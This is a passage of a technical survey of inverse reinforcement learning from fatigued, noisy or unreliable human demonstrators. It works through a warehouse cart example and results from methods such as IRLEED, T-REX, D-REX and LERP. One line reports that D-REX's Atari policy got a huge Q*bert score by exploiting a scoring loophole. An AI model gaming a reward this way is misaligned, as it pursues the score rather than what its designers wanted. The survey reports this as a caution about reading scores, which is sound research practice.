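Hogan and colleagues designed their experiment to separate these possibilities. Before and after exhausting grip work, participants chose between a guaranteed amount of effort and a coin toss between a larger effort and none. The researchers modeled the disutility of an effort x as x^ρ, with a separate parameter for how random the choices were. The average ρ rose from 1.39 to 1.88. At the first value, a person would accept a guaranteed effort of up to 49 units to avoid a coin toss between 80 units and none, and at the second, up to 55. A control group that made the choices twice without the grip work showed no significant change.

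The randomness parameter didn't change significantly either. With only 20 participants, that doesn't rule out a moderate change, and for five of them ρ moved in the opposite direction. Still, the result is hard to explain if fatigue only lowers β.

Müller, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2021), in *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice*, tracked fatigue from one choice to the next. Each of 36 people made 216 choices between squeezing for five seconds to earn 6 to 10 credits and resting for five seconds to earn one. In an earlier test, when they had to carry out only a tenth of their choices, they accepted these offers to squeeze at least 95% of the time. In the main task, they increasingly turned down the high-effort, low-reward offers. Effort and reward still strongly affected the last 27 choices, which Müller and colleagues take as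 evidence against boredom or more random behaviour as the explanation.

Their best model has one kind of fatigue that builds up with work and goes away with rest, and another that only builds up. Both increase the penalty on effort. If the same is true of the worker, a break restores part of the original preferences, and the learner should track the time since the last break as well as the total work done. *Causal role of lateral prefrontal cortex in mental effort and fatigue* models mental work in a similar way, with a penalty that grows with the square of the effort and a term for time on task.

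In the cart example, the worker takes the long aisle on 73% of trips at the end of the shift. This fits a fall in β from 3 to 1. It fits equally well with β staying at 3 and the penalty for walking ten metres rising from 1 point to 1.67, which reduces the long aisle's advantage from 1 point to 0.33. The worker's choices between other pairs of aisles can distinguish these two explanations.

| Choice at the end of the shift | If β falls from 3 to 1 | If ten metres cost 1.67 instead of 1 |
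|---|---|---|
| 30 m dry or 20 m wet | 73% take the dry aisle | 73% take the dry aisle |
| 20 m dry or 30 m dry | 73% take the shorter aisle | 99% take the shorter aisle |
| 20 m dry or 20 m wet | 88% take the dry aisle | 99.8% take the dry aisle |

The last pair is the better reference because both aisles require the same effort. If the worker's dislike of spills stays constant, any decline in accuracy there must come from a change in β. The two dry aisles then show how much the worker's dislike of walking has changed.

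If fatigue has lowered β, the robot should ignore the extra trips through the water. If fatigue has made walking harder, those trips reflect what a tired person wants, and someone has to decide whether a robot that doesn't tire should follow the worker's rested preferences or their tired ones.

### Rewards that drift

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the reward itself change over time:

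rₜ(s) = Σ αₖ,ₜ uₖ(s)

Each uₖ is a "goal map" that gives every state a fixed reward, and the weight αₖ,ₜ determines how much that map counts at time t. The weights follow a random walk, because hunger, thirst and fatigue change slowly compared with single decisions. The algorithm alternates between fitting the maps and fitting the weights, and uses the soft Bellman equations to predict behaviour.

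The study applied its method to two groups of ten mice that explored a maze of 127 junctions for seven hours. For thirsty mice, the method found one reward map centred on the water and another centred on the way home. Water was more rewarding at first, but home became more rewarding after about six seconds. The method predicted new trajectories much better than MaxEnt IRL with a fixed reward.

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow attribute the change partly to fatigue, but they measured only movement, and six seconds is a short time for fatigue to develop. Their model also restarts its clock with every trip into the maze, so it describes changes within a trip rather than over the seven hours. To study a work shift, a researcher would have to measure time from the start of the shift and combine data from many shifts.

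The method has no separate β, because the size of the weights already determines how consistent the choices are. For the rested worker, the weights would be 3 for ten metres of walking and 6 for a wet aisle. At the end of the shift they would be 1 and 2 if β has fallen, or 5 and 6 if the worker minds walking more. The method can therefore detect a change in relative preferences, but it can't distinguish a fall in β from a worker caring less about everything, since both shrink all the weights in proportion. If the weights were 2.5 and 3, walking would have become more important relative to wet aisles, but the weights wouldn't show whether the worker minded walking more or wet aisles less.

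Even this requires both kinds of information throughout the shift. If the worker sees only dry aisles early in the shift and only the choice between dry and wet aisles later, the random walk tends to carry forward the early weight for walking. The learner could then arrive at the same 13 metres as the learner with a single β.

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a changing reward can be ambiguous at every time step, and narrows the possibilities by assuming that the reward switches rarely or is built from a few shared features. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) replaces gradual drift with switches between separate rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does the same, and also lets choices depend on earlier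 events. Switches are a better model of an animal that stops drinking and heads home than of a worker who gradually tires.

A drifting reward isn't in itself evidence of fatigue. *Inverse optimal control with time-varying objectives* (Westermann, Lin and Kulić, 2020) fitted cost weights that changed within single standing jumps. *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reproduced people's reaching movements much more accurately with weights that changed during the reach than with fixed ones. Preferences can also shift as people learn. In most of their samples, Hess and colleagues got a significantly better fit by letting the relative weights change from question to question than by letting only the scale change.

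None of these IRL studies measured how tired the demonstrators were, and no published study seems to have tested an IRL method on demonstrations with measured fatigue. Such a test could draw on the grip experiments by recording the same choices before and after exertion, with a control group that repeats the choices without exertion.

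## Combining demonstrators of unequal reliability

A learner with a log of only one worker often can't distinguish a change in preferences from a change in reliability. Recordings of several workers in the same warehouse can help, because workers who want the same thing don't all make the same mistakes. How much the recordings help depends on whether those mistakes are independent and on what prior information the learner has about the workers.

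### Averaging several attempts at one path

Suppose several workers steer around a puddle along the same intended path, and each cart strays from that path with a standard deviation of 20 cm. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation falls to 10 cm for the average of four trips and to 4 cm for the average of 25. The average can be closer to the intended path than any single trip.

Averaging the workers' trips requires aligning them in time first. Suppose one worker reaches the puddle after four seconds and another after six, and each moves 100 cm to the same side for two seconds. Averaging their positions second by second gives a path that moves only 50 cm to that side, for four seconds. If the puddle extends 70 cm to that side, the averaged path goes through the water, although both workers avoided it.

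Coates, Abbeel and Ng dealt with this problem in *Learning for control from multiple demonstrations* (2008), using an expert pilot's repeated attempts at helicopter aerobatics. They treated the intended trajectory as hidden and each flight as a noisy, unevenly timed copy of it. Their method alternates between two steps:

1. Alignment matches each moment of a recording to a moment on the current estimate of the intended trajectory. A recording may run faster or slower than the estimate, but never backwards.
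2. Smoothing combines the aligned recordings into a new estimate. It uses the noise levels and a model of how the helicopter moves, so the estimate can't jump from one position to another.

The autonomous helicopter then flew the manoeuvres better than the pilot had demonstrated them.

This approach recovers a path rather than a reward, so the result is of little use in a new layout unless an IRL method uses the cleaned path as its demonstration. It also requires everyone to attempt the same path. If half the workers pass the puddle on the left and half on the right, the averaged path goes through the puddle.

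### Estimating each person's reliability

A learner can give more weight to reliable people's choices, even though it can't average choices as it can positions. Suppose the long aisle is either 1 point better or 1 point worse than the short one, and both are equally likely at first. Under the Boltzmann model, each long trip multiplies the odds that the long aisle is better by exp(β), and each short trip divides them by the same amount. A careful worker with β = 3 takes the long aisle once, and a careless worker with β = 0.5 takes the short one four times. The odds are then exp(3 − 4 × 0.5), or about 2.7 to 1, in favour of the long aisle, although four of the five trips used the short one.

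The learner usually has to estimate these β values from the same recordings. From a single worker's choices it can infer only the product of β and the reward, but if two workers share a reward, it can compare them to find the ratio of their β values. Suppose each worker faces two choices, one between dry aisles of 20 and 30 metres and one between 30 dry metres and 20 wet ones. If the log-odds of picking the better option are 1 and 1 for one worker and 3 and 3 for another, the second worker is three times as reliable. A third worker with log-odds of 1 and 3 doesn't fit this pattern for any β. This worker acts as if wetness added 40 metres to an aisle, while the others act as if it added 20.

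Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, allow for both kinds of difference. In their method, IRLEED, demonstrator i has an inverse temperature βᵢ and a reward error εᵢ:

πᵢ(a|s) ∝ exp(βᵢ Q(s,a; θ + εᵢ))

Here θ contains the shared reward weights, and Q comes from the soft Bellman equations. The error εᵢ stays the same throughout a person's demonstrations, so IRLEED doesn't represent drift within one person or reliability that varies from action to action.

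IRLEED looks for the θ, εᵢ and βᵢ that make all the recordings most probable. If gᵢ is the difference between demonstrator i's recorded features and the features that the model predicts for that person, the gradients of the log-likelihood are

- for the shared reward: Σ βᵢ gᵢ
- for each person's reward error: βᵢ gᵢ
- for each person's inverse temperature: (θ + εᵢ) · gᵢ

The shared reward therefore depends most on the people with the highest β. A person's β rises when their recorded behaviour scores higher on their own perceived reward than the model predicts, and falls when it scores lower.

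The likelihood alone can't separate the shared reward from the errors. With three workers and two reward weights, the recordings determine at most six numbers, two for each worker, but IRLEED has eleven unknowns: two shared weights, six error terms and three β values. A shared reward of zero would fit perfectly if each worker's "error" contained everything that worker wants. Beliaev and Pedarsani add a penalty on large errors in their larger experiments, and in their gridworld test they fit the shared reward before adjusting the errors. They prove that the true reward is among the best-fitting solutions, but can't guarantee that IRLEED will find it.

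The gridworld test used five simulated demonstrators, with 40 trajectories from each, at 121 combinations of average β and error size. IRLEED's policies scored 30.3% higher on average than those from maximum entropy IRL, which treated all the trajectories as coming from one expert. The advantage was largest when the demonstrators acted consistently on inaccurate rewards. In one example, the demonstrators visited one corner too often. Maximum entropy IRL gave that corner too much reward, and IRLEED largely corrected this.

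IRLEED also did well on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, where the baseline was IQ, an IRL method that doesn't distinguish between demonstrators. With random actions and reward errors combined, IRLEED scored 1.28 times as much as the best of three demonstrators, and IQ scored 0.68 times as much. But the best demonstrator scored only 171, so IRLEED's result corresponds to about 219 points, less than the 277 scored by the best demonstrator without added errors.

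A test on two Atari games combined recordings of a trained agent with recordings of skilled human players. The human recordings had different colours and frame rates from the simulator, so they were poor training data even though the humans had scored higher. Adding them barely changed IQ's results but raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910 on Space Invaders and from 8,049 to 9,336 on Q\*bert. This is evidence that IRLEED can use data from mismatched sources, but the mismatch came from the recordings, not the players' reliability.

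On a simulated hopping robot, IRLEED did better than IQ when both learned from a mixture of demonstrations from one expert and two partly trained policies, but it still did worse with the mixture than with the expert's data alone. IRLEED also requires each recording to be labelled with who produced it, and a warehouse log may not include that information if workers share carts.

### Learning from a ranking

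A supervisor who can't put a number on anyone's reliability may still be able to say which trips went better. Suppose the log contains three poor trips:

- 50 metres with two wet patches
- 50 metres with one wet patch
- 40 metres with one wet patch

The supervisor ranks them from worst to best in that order. Comparing the first two shows that wet patches are bad, and comparing the last two shows that distance is bad. A learner can infer that a dry 30-metre trip would be better than all three, although nobody demonstrated one. A learner that matched the average features would instead walk about 47 metres and cross 1.3 wet patches per trip.

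Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, use this idea in a method called T-REX. A neural network assigns a reward to each state, and J is the total over a recording. T-REX trains the network to minimise

L = −Σ ln [exp(J(better)) / (exp(J(better)) + exp(J(worse)))]

where the sum runs over ranked pairs. This is the Boltzmann model applied to a choice between two recordings, with β set to 1. Because the method compares short pieces of the recordings, a dozen demonstrations provide thousands of training pairs. A reinforcement learning algorithm then searches for the behaviour with the highest learned reward.

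A ranking rules out the reward that is zero everywhere, which fits any unranked demonstration, but it doesn't necessarily determine how the learner should trade one penalty against another. The supervisor's ranking of the three trips is consistent with any positive penalties for distance and water, so the learner still can't choose between 35 dry metres and 20 wet ones. To choose, it needs a ranking that compares a shorter trip with a drier one.

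In the main tests, the demonstrations came from an agent at different stages of training, and the researchers ranked them by true score. T-REX beat the best of 12 demonstrations in seven of eight Atari games. It also worked well on two of three simulated robots. On the third, a four-legged robot called Ant, T-REX's policy covered a distance of 7, compared with 55 for the best demonstration in the larger set.

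T-REX also learned from novice human players, again ranked by their true scores. It beat the best human recording in three of five games, including Video Pinball, where it scored 20,000 to the human's 4,210. In Montezuma's Revenge, it scored zero, while the best novice scored 2,600. Brown and colleagues note that the games it failed at require players to find their way through a maze and balance several objectives.

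Human rankings contain mistakes too. In a simulated test, T-REX tolerated up to about 15% wrongly ordered pairs. The researchers also asked online workers to compare videos of the Atari demonstrations, collected six answers per pair and used the most common one. These labels were 59% to 88% accurate, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. It failed almost completely at Enduro, which had the least accurate labels.

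Ranking the robot demonstrations by date, with the latest as the best, worked about as well as using their true scores. That makes sense for an agent that improves with practice, but a worker who gets tired may give the worst demonstrations last.

### Making a ranking by adding noise

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removes the need for the supervisor. Its method, D-REX, first trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, then runs that policy at several noise levels, where a level of η means the policy picks a random action with probability η. D-REX ranks the resulting recordings from noisiest to least noisy and passes them to T-REX.

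A policy that copies the cart worker takes the long aisle on 90% of trips, and a completely random one takes it on 50%. If D-REX compares one trip from each, only the copying policy takes the long aisle in 45% of pairs, and only the random one does in 5%. The rest are ties. Fitting the T-REX loss to these pairs gives the long aisle an advantage of ln(45/5) = 2.20, the same value MaxEnt IRL inferred from the original log, so the artificial ranking adds no information about the worker here. In larger tasks it can still help, because the noisy policy reaches states that the demonstrator avoided, and the network learns to give them low rewards.

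D-REX assumes that the demonstrator does better than chance and that more noise makes the copied policy worse. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* reports that performance fell almost steadily as noise increased in its tests. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), a more recent paper on demonstrators of varying skill, cautions that this may not hold in more complex tasks.

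The table compares the two methods on the Atari games that both studies included. Each study used its own demonstrations. Both reported the best of three training runs, so the scores somewhat overstate typical performance.

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
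| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

D-REX also beat the best demonstration on both simulated robots in its study, bringing its total to eight of nine tasks. Its policy got the huge Q\*bert score by exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points, so a high score doesn't prove that the learned reward captures what the demonstrator wanted.

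D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels, so it treats levels of 0.90 and 0.95 the same way as levels of 0.05 and 0.95. Huo, Wang and Xu (2023), in *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning*, correct this in a method called LERP. They start from a demonstrator who misjudges the reward slightly at every decision:

perceived reward = true reward + b × random error

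The errors in LERP's perturbed reward follow a Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random values. If the demonstrator always takes the action that seems best, their choices approximately follow the Boltzmann model, with β = (1 − γ)/b. Each demonstrator's reward errors are fixed in IRLEED, but LERP draws new ones each time, so its perturbed reward is another way to describe random choices.

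Huo and colleagues use this model to derive a limit on how far apart the values of two noisy policies can be. The limit grows with √(ln ηᵢ − ln ηⱼ), where ηᵢ is the higher noise level. LERP therefore divides the difference between two recordings' learned rewards by this square root before applying the T-REX loss. The divisor is 0.23 for noise levels of 0.95 and 0.90, and 1.72 for 0.95 and 0.05. The same difference in learned reward therefore counts more than seven times as much for the similar pair, so the network can satisfy that comparison with a smaller difference. The formula is undefined at a noise level of zero, which was one of the levels in the robot tests, so an implementation must handle that level separately.

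LERP scored highest on 10 of 12 tasks and beat the best demonstration on nine. On new pairs of recordings, its reward ranked the better one higher 92.7% of the time, compared with 89.9% for D-REX. For pairs with similar noise levels, the figures were 82.0% and 76.3%. Extrapolation was less reliable. On the hopping robot, LERP's rewards for recordings from a better-trained agent had a correlation of −0.62 with the true scores, so better recordings tended to get lower rewards. LERP's policy for that robot still scored 2,809, compared with 1,541 for D-REX.

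### When the learner can beat the demonstrator

The D-REX paper gives a condition under which a learner is certain to do better than the demonstrations. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the absolute values of the learned weights add up to at most 1, the condition is

demonstrator's shortfall > F + 2E / (1 − γ)

The shortfall is how much less true reward the demonstrator earns than the best policy. E is the largest error in the learned reward for any state. F is the largest difference in any feature's discounted total between the best policy and the learner's policy.

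A poor demonstrator leaves more room for improvement, but the learned reward must still be accurate. With γ at 0.99 and a largest reward error of 0.05, the demonstrator's shortfall must exceed 10 points even if F is zero. Nobody can check this condition without knowing the true reward.

The condition is also stricter than necessary. The cart worker loses 0.1 points per trip on average. For this single choice, γ can be 0, and F is zero if the robot always takes the long aisle. The condition then requires the learned reward of each aisle to be within 0.05 points of its true value, but the robot picks the right aisle and beats the worker whenever both errors are below 0.5 points.

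Huo and colleagues prove a similar result that doesn't require the reward to be a weighted sum of features:

shortfall > 2√2 R_max / (1 − γ)² × √(Φ − βΨ)

R_max is the largest absolute reward, β is the inverse temperature of the learned policy, and Φ and Ψ are averages that depend on the true Q-values. The condition is easier to meet when the demonstrator is worse, the task is shorter or the learned policy is less random. But the bound offers little practical assurance because it is very loose for long tasks. No shortfall can exceed 2R_max/(1 − γ), so with γ at 0.99 the condition can hold only if the square root is below about 0.007.

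### Known performance gaps instead of a choice model

All these reward-learning methods assume a formula for how people choose or how noise affects a score. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, need no such formula, but they do need one optimal expert and a known limit ξᵢ on how much worse each other expert performs. They keep every reward consistent with this information.

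Suppose an experienced worker who never errs always takes the long aisle, so that aisle's advantage Δ could be any number from zero up. A trainee always takes the short aisle, and the manager knows that this loses at most 1.2 points per trip. Δ must then lie between 0 and 1.2, so the trainee's mistakes rule out every reward that heavily penalizes a wet floor.

The general theorem works the same way. Let ζ(s,a) be the amount by which an action that the optimal expert never takes is worse than the expert's own choice. A reward is feasible if it makes the optimal expert optimal and satisfies

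Σ dᵢ(s) πᵢ(a|s) ζ(s,a) ≤ ξᵢ

for every suboptimal expert i and every starting state. Here dᵢ(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s, and the sum covers the actions that the optimal expert never takes. An expert who behaves just like the optimal one adds nothing. The most useful is one who acts very differently but loses little.

Rare mistakes are less informative. If the trainee took the short aisle on only one trip in ten and lost at most 0.12 points on average, the upper limit on Δ would again be 0.12/0.1 = 1.2, but the learner would need more trips to estimate that share. Poiani and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of samples that grows as S ln(1/δ) q² / (α² p), where S is the number of states, α is the allowed error, δ is the allowed chance of failure, p is the smallest probability of any action the suboptimal experts take, and q is the largest ξᵢ divided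 by p. With the ξᵢ fixed, halving p multiplies this bound by eight, as long as q stays below 1. They also show that sampling every state and action equally often is nearly optimal when the gaps are small. This strategy assumes that the learner can ask what each expert would do in any state, which a warehouse log doesn't allow.

Kim and colleagues do without an optimal expert and keep only the rewards that satisfy every demonstrator's declared limit ε. In their theorems, rewards are nonnegative and sum to 1 over all states and actions. For the cart, rewards of 1 for the long aisle and 0 for the short one meet these conditions and preserve the long aisle's true advantage of 1 point.

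With a limit of 0.1, the original worker's trips left values of Δ from −0.11 to 1. A more careful worker who takes the short aisle on 2% of trips, with a limit of 0.02, narrows the range to between −0.02 and 1. A careless worker who picks at random, with a limit of 0.5, adds nothing. Three of their theorems describe what to expect in general, provided that no declared limit excludes the rewards the learner is looking for:

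- A new demonstrator is certain to narrow the set if their limit is below m/n, where m is the share of their behaviour in state-action pairs that nobody has visited before, and n is the number of pairs already visited. If n is 50 and m is 20%, the limit must be below 0.004. This isn't quite as strict as it looks, because the average reward per pair is also small on this scale.
- Under any reward in the set, the optimal policy loses at most D + ε, where D is the total difference between its visit frequencies and a demonstrator's. The learner can use the best mixture of demonstrators here. For the first worker alone, the bound is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, and the true figure is 0.11.
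- The loss can also be at most δ without any near-optimal demonstrator. Take any reward under which the optimal policy loses more than δ. Some demonstrator must trail the optimal policy by more under this reward than under a correct one that already brings the demonstrator within δ of their limit. The bad reward then breaks the limit, so the learner can discard it.

The last theorem doesn't help with the cart, though it sounds the most useful for flawed demonstrators. If all the reward is on the short aisle, a policy that always takes the long one earns nothing, so no demonstrator can earn less. The theorem's condition therefore fails for every δ below 1, which is the largest possible loss. The condition also fails in any task where some policy can spend more than a share δ of its discounted time on one action that the optimal policy never takes.

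Kim and colleagues also construct datasets in which the D + ε bound is as small as desired, but maximum entropy IRL with a preset β for each person still has a fixed error, as does a ranking method. These examples prove that the older methods can fail where the feasible set succeeds, but not that this usually happens. A manager might estimate the declared limits from delivery times or spill reports, but measuring every worker's loss exactly would require already knowing the reward.

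### Errors that everyone shares

Averaging removes only the part of an error that differs between people. If each worker's error has standard deviation σ and any two workers' errors have correlation ρ, the average of n workers has a standard deviation of

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With σ at 20 cm and ρ at 0.25, the average of 100 workers is still off by about 10 cm. Four workers with independent errors would do about as well. The correlation could come from a lamp that makes the edge of the puddle hard for everyone to see.

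IRLEED has the same weakness. Suppose the true reward deducts 2 points for a wet aisle, but three workers think the deduction is 0.5, 1 and 1.5 points. With known β values and a squared penalty that keeps the individual errors small, the best-fitting shared deduction is the average, 1 point. IRLEED can identify how the workers differ but not the error they share. Beliaev and Pedarsani generated each demonstrator's reward error independently in their simulations, so their results don't show how well IRLEED works when demonstrators share an error.

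An error shared by all the demonstrators can reverse D-REX's ranking. If nobody notices the water and the workers take the short aisle on 90% of trips, they average −3.9 points. Random choices would average −3.5, so adding noise improves the copied policy. D-REX still ranks the noisier trips lower, so it learns to prefer the wet aisle. T-REX can avoid this if the person who ranks the trips knows about the water. Asking more people to rank them helps only if some of those people know about it.

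The feasible-set approach doesn't rule out the true reward as long as the declared limits are right. Workers who take the short aisle on 90% of trips lose 0.9 points on average. A correct limit of 0.9 leaves every value of Δ from −1 to 1 possible, so the learner gains no information but isn't misled. If the manager assumes that these workers, being experienced, lose at most 0.1 points, the range becomes −1 to 0.11, which excludes the true advantage of 1. Adding a hundred workers who make the same mistake equally often, with the same declared limit, would leave that range unchanged.

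## What happens when the assumed model of error is wrong

Every method for flawed demonstrations relies on an assumption about how people err, such as the Boltzmann model or a manager's declared limit. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that human data differ observably from data generated with the standard models, so some misspecification is normal. The damage depends on the kind of mismatch and on what the learner assumes before it sees any behaviour.

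### Why behaviour alone can't separate preferences from errors

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers a learner that assumes nothing about how people err. The paper describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The learner knows the environment and the person's policy π = p(R) perfectly, but not p or R.

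Every reward function then fits the behaviour, because some planner produces π whatever reward it receives. If the worker always takes the long aisle, at least three explanations are possible:

- The worker prefers the long aisle and chooses well.
- The worker prefers the short aisle and always chooses the worse option.
- The worker has no preference and takes the long aisle out of habit.

New layouts help when the demonstrator is known to choose well, but not here. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward R as p would treat −R. Then −p(−R) = p(R), because the two minus signs cancel, so the first two explanations predict the same behaviour in every warehouse.

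A robot can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously. Suppose the long aisle's advantage could be anything from −1 to 1. A robot that always takes the long aisle loses 1 point per trip in the worst case. Choosing by coin toss reduces the worst-case loss to 0.5, and no policy does better. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, in general, for any policy, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

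Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and a reward. Applying the planner to the reward yields the policy, so no such program can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But an explanation in which the person has no preferences and always follows the policy takes hardly any more code than the policy itself, so it is about as simple as possible. They argue that a realistic account of someone's preferences and biases is longer, and that the reversed version, in which the person has the opposite preferences and acts against them, is only two minus signs longer still. This part of the argument is semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language.

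Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs assumptions it can't get from observation. One such assumption is that a demonstrator is trying to do the task well and usually succeeds. This rules out a worker who always chooses the worse option and a worker who has no preference, but the learner still can't tell whether a worker who takes the wet aisle overlooks the water or doesn't mind it.

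### Learning the errors from data

A learner could try to infer the planner as well as the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann mention two assumptions researchers have used to do this. One is that the planner is close to noisily rational, which excludes the reversed planner. The other is that the learner has training examples from which it can learn the planner directly. For the cart, a manager might create such examples by paying the worker a bonus for using one aisle, but would have to know how much the worker valued the bonus.

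In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Shah and colleagues tried to learn biases from demonstrations of several similar tasks. According to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022), Shah and colleagues concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports that the method improved very little on the Boltzmann model, and that Shah and colleagues blamed the brittleness of their deep learning model compared with exact planning. The result therefore leaves open how well the idea would work with a better planner.

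### Which mismatches leave the reward usable

Skalse and Abate assume unlimited data and a learner that finds a reward for which the assumed model predicts the observed policy. They work out when this reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward, and when it also ranks all other policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Same optimal policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
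| Optimal behaviour | Only if the assumption is exactly right | Not guaranteed even then |
| Boltzmann | If every action has some probability and the best actions are the most frequent | Only if nothing but β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | If only β is wrong, and in other cases that have no simple description | Only if nothing but β is wrong |

The Boltzmann model tolerates the most departures from its assumptions, including a worker who sometimes lapses, but the best action must still be the most frequent one. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a driver who overlooks ice, and this driver can fail that condition because the action he takes most often may not be the best. The tolerance of the maximum causal entropy model is harder to characterise because a demonstrator who follows it may often take a worse action that leaves more options open.

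The ranking of policies matters when the best one isn't available. For the worker with β = 2.20 who lapses on 10% of trips, a Boltzmann learner estimated the penalty for ten extra metres at 1.8 and for thirty at 2.9. Suppose forklifts leave the robot a choice between one thirty-metre detour and two ten-metre detours. The two short detours have a total penalty of 3.6, so the robot picks the thirty-metre detour, although the worker would rather walk twenty extra metres.

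In Skalse and Abate's analysis, a wrong β is tolerable only if the demonstrator's β is the same for every decision under a given reward function, though it may differ between reward functions. A worker whose β falls during the shift doesn't meet this condition. Their guarantees also cover only the original environment. If the transition probabilities or the discount factor change, even a correct model of the demonstrator can't guarantee the right optimal policy.

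### How a small departure can cause a large error

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) replace these yes-or-no standards with a distance between rewards. They remove the parts of each reward that don't affect the ranking of policies, rescale what remains to the same size, and take half the distance between the results. The final distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies identically, about 0.5 if they are unrelated, and 1 if they rank policies in opposite orders.

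By this measure, the Boltzmann model keeps the error below ε only if the demonstrator behaves exactly like a Boltzmann demonstrator whose reward is within ε of the true one, so the mistakes must look like the result of a slightly different preference.

Behaviour close to what the model assumes can still lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. Suppose the long aisle is better by 0.01 points for one worker and worse by 0.01 for another. With β at 2.20, the first takes it on 50.5% of trips and the second on 49.5%. Their behaviour is almost the same, but their rewards are at distance 1. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous model, including the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, has such cases, so no limit on policy error, however strict, guarantees a distance below 1.

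In this example, the reversal loses only 0.01 points per trip, which the distance doesn't show because it ignores scale. For a worker who takes the long aisle on 90% of trips, an error of one percentage point changes the estimated advantage from 2.20 to either 2.09 or 2.31. The theorem rules out a universal guarantee, but it doesn't imply that a typical small error does much harm.

Their results on the discount factor are more surprising. Suppose the learner assumes γ = 0.99, but the worker's γ is 0.98. Suppose also that a second reward adds to the true one a bonus of 198 for entering the wet aisle and a penalty of 200 for leaving it one step later. At 0.99 the two cancel, since 198 − 0.99 × 200 = 0, so the learner can't distinguish this reward from the true one. At 0.98 the bonus exceeds the discounted penalty by 2 points, which makes the wet aisle better by 1 point instead of worse by 1.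 A smaller difference in γ has the same effect if the bonus and penalty are larger.

Wrong transition probabilities cause a similar problem. A reward of 90 when the cart's wheel catches and −10 when it doesn't averages zero if the wheel catches 10% of the time, but 2 if it catches 12% of the time. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, the standard models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. In their earlier paper, they presumed that small errors of this kind would leave the policies similar.

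These examples depend on strange rewards, such as a bonus for entering an aisle and a penalty for leaving it. A learner that scores only metres and wet aisles can't represent such a reward. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but the restricted set must still include the true reward. For the cart, much of the protection comes from using a short list of features, and that protection fails if the worker cares about something that isn't on the list.

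### When a better error model means a better reward

Hong and colleagues measure the mismatch between the true and assumed models of the demonstrator by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of an action's true probability to its assumed probability. They measure the resulting error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

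Their worst case is as bad as Skalse and Abate's. For any task with continuous actions, any log and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the model but leads the learner to an error of more than half the largest possible squared distance. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1 and behaves as the learner expects unless the reward parameter is below 0.001, in which case numbers very near the one in the log become a billion times as likely. The range of these numbers is so narrow that the overall behaviour hardly changes. But the logged number is strong evidence that the parameter is below 0.001, and the learner does not treat it as such.

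Someone has to know the log in advance to construct this demonstrator. Glare and floor joints don't single out the exact actions that a log will contain, so Hong and colleagues reasonably regard the case as unlikely in practice. They prove a more useful bound for demonstrators who satisfy a further condition:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

The divergence is an average over the states the demonstrator visits, under the true reward. The condition, strong log-concavity, requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards at a rate of at least c as the reward parameters change. So once an action's probability starts to fall as a parameter rises, it can't increase again as the parameter rises further.

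For the cart's Boltzmann choice, the curvature is the probability of the long aisle times that of the short one, which is 0.09 at odds of nine to one and 0.001 at 999 to one. Because c must hold for every reward the learner considers, 2/c is about 22 if those rewards allow advantages up to 2.20 and about 2,000 if they allow advantages up to 6.91. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the learner has to allow for very careful demonstrators.

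Lapses violate the condition. Strong log-concavity would require the short aisle's log-probability to fall faster and faster, but with lapses on 10% of trips it levels off at −3. The bound therefore doesn't cover one of the most common accidental errors, although a learner that uses the lapse model can handle lapses without difficulty.

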